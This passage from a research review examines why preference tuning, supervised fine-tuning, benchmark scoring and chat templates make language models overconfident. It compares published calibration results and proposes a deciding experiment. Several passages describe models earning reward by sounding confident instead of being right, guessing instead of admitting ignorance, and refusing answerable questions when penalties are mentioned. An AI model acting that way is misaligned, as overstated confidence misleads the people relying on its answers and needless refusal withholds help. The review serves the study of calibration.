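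Across both models and both answer styles, PPO-C had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons, and PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23. Accuracy was similar. The improvement was large on the easier datasets, but the models remained severely overconfident on GSM8K.

The corrections improved discrimination much less reliably. AUROC rose in 16 of the 24 comparisons for PPO-C and 13 for PPO-M, so the corrections mostly lowered the confidence scores without making them much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, Leng and colleagues found that the ordinary PPO model tended to give a score of 10, while the PPO-M model tended to give 9.

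A weakness of the PPO-C formula is that, for any given answer, the reward is linear in $s$. A model therefore does best by stating full confidence when it expects an answer to score even slightly above average, and zero confidence when it expects a score slightly below. Training that reached this optimum would produce only extreme numbers, which a proper scoring rule would not. The good results therefore probably depend on training stopping well short of this optimum.

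Strengthening the correction by raising the multiplier in the formula from 0.5 to 2 cut the ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046. But it also lowered the model's scores on two tests of how well a model responds to general requests, from 8.03 to 7.87 on MT-Bench and from 14.7 to 13.7 on Arena-Hard. Using PPO-M and PPO-C together gave an ECE of 0.177 on CommonsenseQA, worse than using either alone.

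The DPO version of the correction, which adds the PPO-M comparisons to the usual DPO loss, worked better. On CommonsenseQA, it cut the ECE of a DPO-tuned Mistral-7B from 0.177 to 0.051. Ordinary DPO on the same data reached 0.116, so extra training accounts for part of the gain. Here the stated confidence became more informative as well as lower. AUROC rose in all 12 comparisons with the original DPO model, and on GSM8K with chain of thought it rose from 0.53 to 0.72.

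### What human raters prefer

A reward model's bias does not prove that its human raters shared it. Preference datasets rarely contain stated confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues note, so raters cannot have directly trained a reward model to favour "Confidence: 9". The model may instead have learned an association between assured language and good answers and extended it to numbers.

The evidence about human raters is weaker. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examines preference datasets used in chat tuning and reports that human annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. It also identifies RLHF as a key contributor to overconfident wording. But preferred and rejected answers usually differ in length, tone and correctness too. Hedges may be more common in rejected answers because those answers are worse, so counting hedges cannot by itself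 show that raters disliked them. A more direct test would show raters the same answer with and without a hedge.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments with people measured reliance rather than preference. They showed 25 participants 106 obscure questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that expressed certainty and looked up the answer for about 90% of those that expressed doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain statements such as "The answer is", so removing a hedge is enough for people to treat a model as certain.

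Three further experiments each had 25 new participants, who played 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. One group saw five confidently worded errors in the first 20 rounds. Their scores fell and stayed lower in the remaining rounds, even though the wording was reliable by then. The samples were small, but the results suggest that a few confident errors can reduce trust in a system for some time.

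Relying on confident wording can be reasonable. Zhou and colleagues also put 284 MMLU questions to nine chat models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, using 49 prompts. When the prompt didn't encourage it, only 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for those that expressed doubt and 25% expected from guessing. A rater who couldn't check the facts would therefore do better on average by choosing the confident answer. But once training rewards the answers raters choose, a model can earn the reward just by sounding more confident, and confident wording then stops being a useful sign that an answer is right.

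Even raters with better judgement would struggle to assess calibration, because it is a property of groups of answers and a rater usually sees two replies to one prompt. If a model answers "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra", the rater cannot tell from that reply how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. Hedging every answer would be useless, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, so some dislike of hedging is understandable, but raters may be unable to tell a useful hedge from an empty one.

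### When "I don't know" scores zero

Automatic grading can reward overconfidence even when no human prefers it. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks work like an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A student who is unsure should always guess, because guessing might earn a point and carries no penalty.

The formal version assumes that a model is given the marking scheme but not the right answer. If the model assigns some answer a probability $p > 0$ of being right, that answer has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however small $p$ is. This also holds for a model that can search the web, because some searches won't settle the question.

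Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when unsure, it scores 60% and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores about 68% and makes about 320 errors. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the model higher if it guessed.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests for invented facts will not help much while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing.

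Their paper contains no experiment that trains the same model under different marking schemes. The argument also depends on a link between benchmarks and training, since a benchmark score does not change a model's weights by itself. The link is direct in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy reward, for example, did not distinguish a wrong answer from an honest refusal to guess. In other kinds of training the link is indirect, because developers choose data and methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores.

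### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows this score for three levels of confidence.

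| Threshold | Penalty for an error | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) An examiner could get the same effect without negative marks by giving $t$ points for "I don't know" and none for an error. Some human exams, including Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers.

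The proposal differs from earlier penalty schemes because the instructions state the threshold. If the penalty were hidden, some penalties would favour a cautious model and others a bold one, so developers would have to agree on the right penalty. Stating the threshold lets a single model adjust its answers to each test. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and an examiner can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for its confidence as a percentage. They want to add such thresholds to the main benchmarks instead of creating separate tests. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the idea as a training reward, averaging over thresholds to produce a form of the Brier score.

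Some evidence suggests that models respond to this kind of incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and errors.

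However, a model can give fewer wrong answers without applying the threshold. It might refuse more questions whenever the instructions mention a penalty, including ones it would have got right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of stated scoring rules in open models, draws this distinction in its title. A convincing test would have to show that a model answers questions it is 80% confident about when the threshold is 75% and declines them when it is 90%.

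Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad and ignores other ways of expressing doubt, such as hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. For instance, a model could say that a birthday is "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date or refusing to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a column for calibration, which they consider compatible with the new scoring. In 2026 they still described the change in scoring as a suggestion, not as something the main benchmarks had adopted.

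### How far the explanation reaches

Biased rewards directly encourage a model to drop its hedges, state high confidence numbers and answer questions it should decline. They cannot account for all of its stated overconfidence, because Leng and colleagues' models were already badly overconfident after SFT, before any preference tuning. At that stage, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.861 on GSM8K and got only 12% of its direct answers right.

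Token and sampled-answer confidence are harder to explain this way. If the reward is higher for "It's Canberra" than for "I think it's Canberra", and higher by the same amount for "It's Sydney" than for "I think it's Sydney", the model may express less doubt without becoming any more likely to answer Canberra. Its confidence, measured by grouping sampled replies by meaning, would then be the same as before.

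The answer probabilities do change if the model hedges some answers more than others. Suppose it says Canberra 60% of the time, always plainly, and Sydney 40% of the time, hedging three-quarters of those answers. If training multiplies the odds of plain replies over hedged ones by 7.4, as in the earlier example, Canberra rises to 81%. Sydney becomes less likely because most of its answers were hedged, even though the reward doesn't depend on which city the model names. This could make a model overconfident in its answer probabilities as well as its wording, though none of these experiments tested for it.

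When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, there is no hedge to remove and usually no option to abstain. A preference for confident wording therefore cannot directly explain the tenfold rise in GPT-4's ECE on MMLU. It could do so indirectly if training on confident language also sharpens the probabilities of the letters, but that would have to be shown. Otherwise, the explanation would have to come from the sharpening that occurs without any biased rater.

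## Which training stage does the damage

Rewards can explain only the overconfidence that appears after preference tuning or reinforcement learning begins. Supervised instruction tuning (SFT) usually comes earlier and uses log loss, as pretraining does. If SFT alone makes a calibrated base model overconfident, then rewards cannot be the whole cause, and training on log loss does not guarantee calibration.

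Most before-and-after comparisons cannot show which training stage does the damage because they include only a base model and a finished chat model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* attributes most of the rise in expected calibration error (ECE) to instruction tuning, but it uses that term for every stage after pretraining. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also compares base models with instruction-tuned variants, and finds the tuned models more overconfident in every language tested, including those unlikely to appear in the tuning data. The damage therefore seems to extend well beyond the material in the training examples.

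### The case against supervised tuning

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tuned the base model LLaMA-7B themselves so they could measure its calibration after each pass over the data. They compared two sets of instructions and answers. One, Alpaca, has 52,000 pairs that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. The other has 11,000 pairs that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project. The researchers cut the sets to the same size and trained for three passes, adjusting all the model's weights in some runs and only a small LoRA adapter in others.

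They then tested the models on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing the letter of an MMLU answer. SFT generally worsened calibration on all three, and fine-tuning all the weights on Alpaca worsened it the most. Accuracy stayed fairly stable. The OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model on MMLU after one pass, but its ECE rose quickly in later passes. With LoRA, extra passes often raised the ECE by only about 0.001.

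Zhu and colleagues also tested saved versions of Pythia, a family of open base models, and found that calibration mostly improved or held steady during pretraining. They suspect that the size and variety of the data explain why instruction tuning has a different effect. When they mapped the answers in the two instruction sets by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. But the sets also differ in style and in who wrote them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

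Zhu and colleagues next applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers. Three passes caused no significant rise in ECE. However, they used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, which their SFT runs had shown limits the damage to calibration, and the model was already miscalibrated before RLHF began. The experiment shows that SFT can cause overconfidence on its own, but it is little evidence of what heavier preference tuning would do to a well-calibrated model.

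### How log loss can cause overconfidence

Log loss rewards true probabilities only on the examples a model trains on, so repeating examples during instruction tuning can make the model overconfident. Each instruction usually comes with a single answer, and once the model has memorised that answer, it can lower the loss by raising the answer's probability towards 100%. If this confidence carries over to new questions, the model might assign its answers 99% probability when only 70% are right. The log loss on those questions would be high, but training never measures it. Pretraining rarely repeats a passage often enough for this to happen.

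Training on a chat model's answers can also pass on its sharpened probabilities, even without any reward, because those answers can vary less than the correct ones do. Suppose one answer is right for 60% of a group of similar-looking questions, but the chat model that writes the training data always gives that answer. A student model that minimises log loss on this data will learn to give that answer a probability of 100%. This matches the teacher exactly but is 40 percentage points too high.

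The form of the SFT loss can cause overconfidence only in combination with something else, such as repetition or narrow data. Huang and colleagues blame the form itself, because it counts only the recorded token as right and so penalises spreading probability over alternatives. But pretraining also has one recorded token at each position and still produces calibrated models.

### Facts the model does not know

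Another suspicion is that SFT teaches a model to assert things it does not know. If an annotator writes an obscure person's birthday that the model has never seen, the model may learn to give a definite date whenever someone asks for one. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea on the base model PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked the model each factual question with ten different sets of solved examples, sampled many answers, and labelled the fact unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

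The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything, the unknown facts greatly reduced accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on new questions with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. Even on questions that the original model had reliably answered, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The overall score of a model trained only on the best-known facts barely changed, from 40.5% to 40.0%.

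Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, so their result does not show that the wrong answers were confident. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a more direct finding, that learning new facts makes the learned answers much more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

An experiment that did measure confidence suggests the opposite. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA and varied the ratio of unknown to known facts. Calibration was best with only unknown facts and worsened as the share of known facts rose. With known facts, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged above 85% for right and wrong answers alike. With unknown facts, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence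 better separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for known facts.

The selection of training questions may explain this. If a developer trains a model only on questions it already answers correctly, its accuracy on that set is 100%, so 100% confidence minimizes the log loss. That confidence is far too high on new questions that the model gets right 70% of the time. Training on facts the model doesn't know should reduce its confidence at first, because those facts contradict its initial answers.

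Both results can be true, because they concern different measures and perhaps different stages of learning. Unknown facts may keep the model's confidence down while it is still getting them wrong, then harm accuracy once it has memorised them. In that case, filtering out unknown facts, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest, would protect accuracy but could worsen calibration. Wang and colleagues tried the opposite, removing a quarter of the known examples, which improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. They started from a chat-tuned version of Llama3-8B, so their experiment does not show what the first round of SFT does to a base model.

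### Label smoothing

If SFT causes overconfidence by pushing training answers towards 100%, a less extreme target should help. Label smoothing replaces the recorded token's target of 1 with a mixture. With a smoothing rate $\beta$ and a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, the loss at each position is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(1-\beta)\,\delta_k + \frac{\beta}{K}\right]\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives token $k$, and $\delta_k$ is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for the others. When $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on a memorised token is lowest at a probability of about 90%, so there is no gain from going higher. This is a blunt correction, since it discourages near-certainty even where the model is always right.

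Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned several models with and without label smoothing. The table gives the ECE on MMLU after ordinary SFT and after SFT with label smoothing ($\beta = 0.1$). Accuracy differed between the two by about a point at most.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
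| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing helped in every case. The figures for ordinary SFT also show how much depends on the data. With the same loss function, switching from Alpaca to OpenHermes, another instruction set, roughly halved the error for Mistral-7B and cut it by two thirds for Llama-3-8B. Alpaca was the most harmful set for both models, as it had been for Zhu and colleagues. This is probably not only because Alpaca is synthetic, since the Tülu 3 mixture also includes synthetic examples, according to the OLMo 2 report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The choice of data made almost no difference for Gemma-2-2B.

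The table does not include the base models, so it does not show how much error SFT added. But Llama-3-8B's ECE after SFT was only 0.038 on this test, so SFT cannot have raised it by more than that.

Huang, Lu and Zeng also offer a theoretical reason why SFT harms calibration, but it is weaker evidence than their experiments. They use an upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar questions that rises as a model's internal features become more alike, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning makes those features more alike. A higher limit allows a larger error but doesn't show that the error is larger, and the derivation assumes a much simpler predictor than a language model.

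Wang and colleagues apply smoothing or a similar penalty only to examples the model already knows, which they identify during training by their low loss. On Llama3-8B, this reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. That fits their view that known examples cause the overconfidence.

### The case for supervised tuning

Two studies find that SFT does little of the damage and DPO does most of it. Nakkiran et al. tested sampled answers, and He et al. tested multiple-choice questions. Both studied the same models, the sequence from Mistral-7B to Zephyr. Zephyr's developers used 200,000 UltraChat dialogues for SFT and the UltraFeedback pairs for DPO. The studies' agreement makes a measurement error less likely, but they cover only one case of SFT followed by one case of DPO.

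Huang and colleagues also tested this sequence and the one from Llama-3.1-8B to Tülu 3. For Tülu 3, which stage does the damage depends on the measure. The next table shows how much each stage added, calculated from the published figures.

| Stage | Fall in first-token entropy | Extra errors at 95%+ confidence | Rise in share wrong at 95%+ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.81 | 195 | 3.9 points |
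| DPO | 0.67 | 363 | 3.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.21 | 231 | 1.9 points |

In Tülu 3, DPO added the most confident errors, but SFT did slightly more than DPO to make confident answers less reliable, and SFT narrowed the model's choice of first token the most. These results may overstate SFT's effect if the prompt changed at the same time, as it did in Huang and colleagues' main comparison. Even so, they count against the view that SFT is harmless. The SFT data was large and varied, so a small dataset cannot explain them.

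The most favourable result for SFT comes from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model, on the same data using SFT, DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, then tested each copy on seven tasks. For tasks with fixed options, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

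| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by almost four fifths and improved discrimination. GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although Xie and colleagues say that both methods made confidence less reliable. They attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy. That roughly accounts for the GRPO result, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but it fits DPO less well, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6.

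The experiment shows that log loss can calibrate a model on the tasks it trains on, as the theory predicts. The training data covered all seven test tasks and included the yes-or-no question about the model's own answers. Ordinary SFT teaches a model to respond to general requests, and researchers then test it on other tasks, so the result does not contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that a few passes over Alpaca made a model overconfident on MMLU.

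### What could reconcile the results

| Starting model | Studies | Effect of SFT | Effect of preference tuning or reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base | Zhu and colleagues | Worse, especially with Alpaca | Little further change |
| Mistral-7B, base (to Zephyr) | He and colleagues; Nakkiran and colleagues | Little change | Much worse |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base (to Tülu 3) | Huang and colleagues | Worse | Worse again |
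| Qwen3-4B, chat | Xie and colleagues | Much better | Slightly better |

The match between training data and test questions probably explains most of the difference between the first and last rows. The number of passes also matters. A single pass over a suitable dataset improved LLaMA-7B's calibration on MMLU, but further passes undid the gain. Early in SFT, a model may just be learning how to answer multiple-choice prompts.

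Which stage appears to cause the overconfidence depends partly on what earlier stages had already done to the model. Zhu and colleagues began RLHF with a model that SFT had already made overconfident, while Zephyr's SFT version was still fairly well calibrated when DPO began. The later training also differs in strength, from training a LoRA adapter in one case to updating the whole network in others.

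Finally, the studies measure different kinds of confidence. SFT on plain, direct answers could raise the probability of a particular wording without changing how often a model gives each answer, and only a measure based on meaning would ignore that change. For models that reason before answering, it also matters when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that SFT gives a useful confidence signal during reasoning, while reinforcement learning gives poorly calibrated confidence before reasoning but the most useful signal after it. A ranking of the stages at one of these points may therefore not hold at another.

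### An experiment that would decide

None of these studies starts from a base model and varies the data and the training objective separately. Researchers could do this with OLMo 2, whose developers follow Tülu 3's sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning and document the data for each stage.

Researchers could first tune the base model separately on a narrow dataset and a varied one of the same size, with one pass and with several passes over each. They would then train each resulting model in two separate runs, one using DPO on a set of preference pairs and the other using SFT on only the preferred replies from those pairs. Both runs would use the same preferred text for the same number of steps, so any difference in calibration would come from the DPO loss and the rejected replies it uses. Applying DPO directly to the base model would show whether the order matters.

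The researchers would ask every checkpoint the same questions in the same format and measure letter probabilities, agreement in meaning among sampled answers, and stated confidence. They would report accuracy alongside ECE and use Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort the questions by whether the base model knew the answer.

The explanations predict different results. If SFT causes overconfidence through repetition and narrow data, training for only one pass over varied data should mostly prevent it. DPO should still make the model overconfident however many preference pairs the developers collect, because the sharpening that comes from maximising reward does not depend on memorisation. But if SFT on the preferred replies caused just as much overconfidence as DPO, the replies themselves would be the likelier cause.

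Researchers could answer some of this without new training by testing the published versions of Olmo 3's chat model. But those versions all went through SFT first, so testing them cannot show what DPO would do to a base model without SFT. The OLMo 2 team also ran DPO on a single SFT model at several learning rates and compared average benchmark scores. Measuring calibration across such a series would show whether stronger preference tuning causes more overconfidence when the earlier training is the same.

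## How much is due to prompt format and to whose answer it is

Some of the measured gap may come from how researchers ask the question. A base model may continue the word "Answer:" with a sentence when the test scores only a single letter. A chat model usually receives the question inside a chat template that its base model never saw. Either difference can change the measured confidence, even if both models are equally sure of the answer.

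### Answer and format

He and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting the probability of a reply $y$ to a question $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

Here $F$ is the format of the reply, such as opening with the letter of an option. The first factor is the probability that the model chooses that option if it uses that format, and the second is the probability that it uses the format. The table applies this formula to an invented group of questions on which the preferred option is right 70% of the time.

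| Model and prompt | Opens with a letter | Chooses the preferred option if it does | Measured confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Base, five examples | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Chat | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Without examples, the base model looks underconfident by 49 points, but only because it often begins its reply with something other than an answer letter. Chat tuning raises both factors in this example, and only the rise in the answer factor causes overconfidence. The format factor matters because He and colleagues measured each letter's probability over the whole vocabulary. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to one cancels the format factor.

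He and colleagues tested Llama and Llama 2 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with the chat models Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Without examples, the base models put little probability on the answer letters and were underconfident. Adding five solved examples raised the letters' total probability and sharply reduced the expected calibration error (ECE). In a second version of the prompt, the options had labels such as "(A)" and the prompt ended with an opening bracket, so the reply had already begun in the right format. Calibration then depended much less on the examples, which suggests that they had helped mainly by showing the format.

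The chat models were overconfident in both versions, with or without examples in the prompt. Without examples, they still had a lower ECE than their base models on a few tasks, because the base models were so underconfident. In these tests, a poor prompt for the base model therefore made the damage from chat tuning look smaller than it was.

However, examples do not always help base models, as Zhang and colleagues found on reasoning questions. Those examples included written explanations, so they changed more than the opening of the reply. But even when LLaMA-30B only had to say whether a film review was positive, its ECE rose from 0.083 with no examples to 0.163 with one, then fell to 0.080 with eight.

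Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating one film review instead of showing eight different ones. LLaMA-7B had an ECE of 0.064 with eight different examples, but 0.111 or 0.219 with repetition, depending on how they repeated it. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 82% or 61%. This suggests that varied examples do more than show the format, because otherwise repeating one should have worked nearly as well. However, repeating a positive review may also push the model towards answering "positive", so the test doesn't isolate the effect of varied examples.

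### Training the two parts separately

To find out whether changing the answer's format or changing the choice of answer harms calibration, He and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on an artificial task in which the model is given an English word and has to pick the option that contains it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they calculated the loss on the opening bracket, the letter or both. In DPO, the two replies in a pair differed in format ("(A)" against "It's (A)"), in the chosen letter or in both. They trained only a LoRA adapter, then tested the models on MMLU with no examples in the prompt.

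| What training changed | Accuracy on the artificial task after SFT | Accuracy after DPO | Calibration on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 63.5% | 95.8% | Close to that of the base model with examples |
| Choice of letter | 100% | 100% | Overconfident, most of all after DPO |
| Both | 100% | 99.95% | Overconfident |

The untrained model scored 70.3% on the artificial task. Training on format alone made it more likely to open with a bracket and left its MMLU calibration intact. Training it to choose the right letter made it overconfident on MMLU, although the task taught it nothing about MMLU's subjects. This is good evidence that overconfidence can spread from one kind of question to another through the answer factor. DPO probably did the most harm when the pairs differed only in the letter because its loss then directly rewards a wider gap between letters.

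The DPO version of format training changed more than format, since it also raised accuracy on the artificial task by 25 points. The DPO loss covers the whole reply, so it can also raise the probability of the right letter after an opening bracket. But both replies in a pair contain the same letter, which probably kept this effect too small to harm MMLU calibration.

Every question in the artificial task also has an obvious right answer. Once a model gets them all right, full confidence is calibrated on that task and becomes a problem only on harder questions. The experiment does not include a task that the model keeps getting partly wrong, so it cannot show that all training on answers causes overconfidence. Xie and colleagues found that SFT that covered the tasks they later tested improved calibration.

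Ordinary chat tuning changes format and answers together, in different ways at different stages. He et al. followed two sequences of published models on MMLU, again with no examples in the prompt but with bracketed answer options. From LLaMA-7B to AlpacaFarm's chat model, confidence rose after SFT and again after PPO, the reinforcement learning stage. From Mistral-7B to Zephyr, it stayed level during SFT and rose sharply with DPO. The probability of the opening bracket changed at every stage, but these changes did not match the changes in confidence. The AlpacaFarm result differs from that of Zhu et al., who started from the same base model and found that RLHF did little further damage to calibration, though they trained only a LoRA adapter at that stage.

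### Adding the chat template

He et al. compared base and chat models mostly with plain prompts. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured the template's effect separately in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They put MMLU questions to six base models, to the chat versions with the same plain prompt, and to the chat versions with their templates. They measured confidence as the probability of the option's letter. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the total rise in ECE came with the template.

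| Model | Base | Chat, no template | Chat, with template | Template's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 16% |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 17% |

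On average, tuning raises ECE by 13.1 points and the template adds another 2.7. Accuracy also rises, by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template, so lost accuracy cannot explain the higher ECE. But the averages depend heavily on Gemma 3 4B, whose ECE rises from 6.2 to 42.1 points. In Llama 3.1 70B, the best-calibrated chat model, the template adds slightly more error than tuning does.

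Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they counted all four options when calculating ECE, but their figures seem to use the usual measure, which counts only the preferred option. The chat version of Gemma 3 4B gets 42% of the questions wrong. If it always put full confidence in one letter, its ECE would be 0.42 for the preferred option and about 0.21 across all four. The published figure is 0.421, which is too high for the four-option measure. The sample also seems small. Fifteen of the eighteen published accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. An accuracy measured on so few questions has a standard error of almost 3 points. The template raised ECE in all six models, so the direction is fairly credible, but the shares for single models are rough.

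None of these prompts contained solved examples, yet the base models were fairly well calibrated, unlike the older ones that He and colleagues tested. Developers now often include questions and instructions in pretraining data, as Olmo 3's did, which may teach a base model to answer with a letter. If the researchers rescaled the letters' probabilities, that would also remove the underconfidence.

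The prompt's wording also changed between the second and third conditions, along with the template. The plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the templated one contains an instruction to answer the question. Kim and Kang tested such differences separately, always with a template. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the assistant's changed the ECE of token confidence by 0.031 on average, but adding an instruction to give only a short answer changed it by 0.175. Some of the 2.7 points may therefore come from the new wording.

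Kim and Kang also found that the prompt affects how well token confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. For the same answers, the AUROC of token confidence averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

In a smaller test, He and colleagues put their questions into a conversation format. With five examples, the chat models' accuracy and ECE were about the same as with plain prompts. Without examples, the models were underconfident when the options were plain letters and overconfident when the letters were in brackets.

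### Asking a model to rate an answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues next had the models rate answers in three ways. In P(True), the model decides whether an answer is correct, and its confidence is the probability it gives to "true". In the other two, the model states its confidence, either as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

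Each model rated all four options in turn, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong. A model that assigned 100% confidence to every option would have an ECE of 0.75, and one that always assigned 25% would have an ECE of zero. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Chat, no template | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
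| Chat, template, answer in assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat, template, answer in user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

The base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, since pretraining does not directly target calibration. Tuning increased the calibration error in all 18 combinations of model and method. The template's effect was less consistent, lowering the error or leaving it practically unchanged in 6 of the 18.

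### Whose answer it is

The last two rows of the table differ in who appears to have given the answer. The researchers put it either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had already replied, or in the user's message. The models' confidence in the same answer was higher when it was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias.

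They repeated the comparison on other tasks and on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The next table shows how much higher the ECE was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options, six open models | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| MMLU without options, six open models | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| GSM8K, six open models | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
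| TruthfulQA, six open models | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.113 |

The size of the effect varied widely. On MMLU with phrases, it was 0.025 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.436 for Qwen3 30B.

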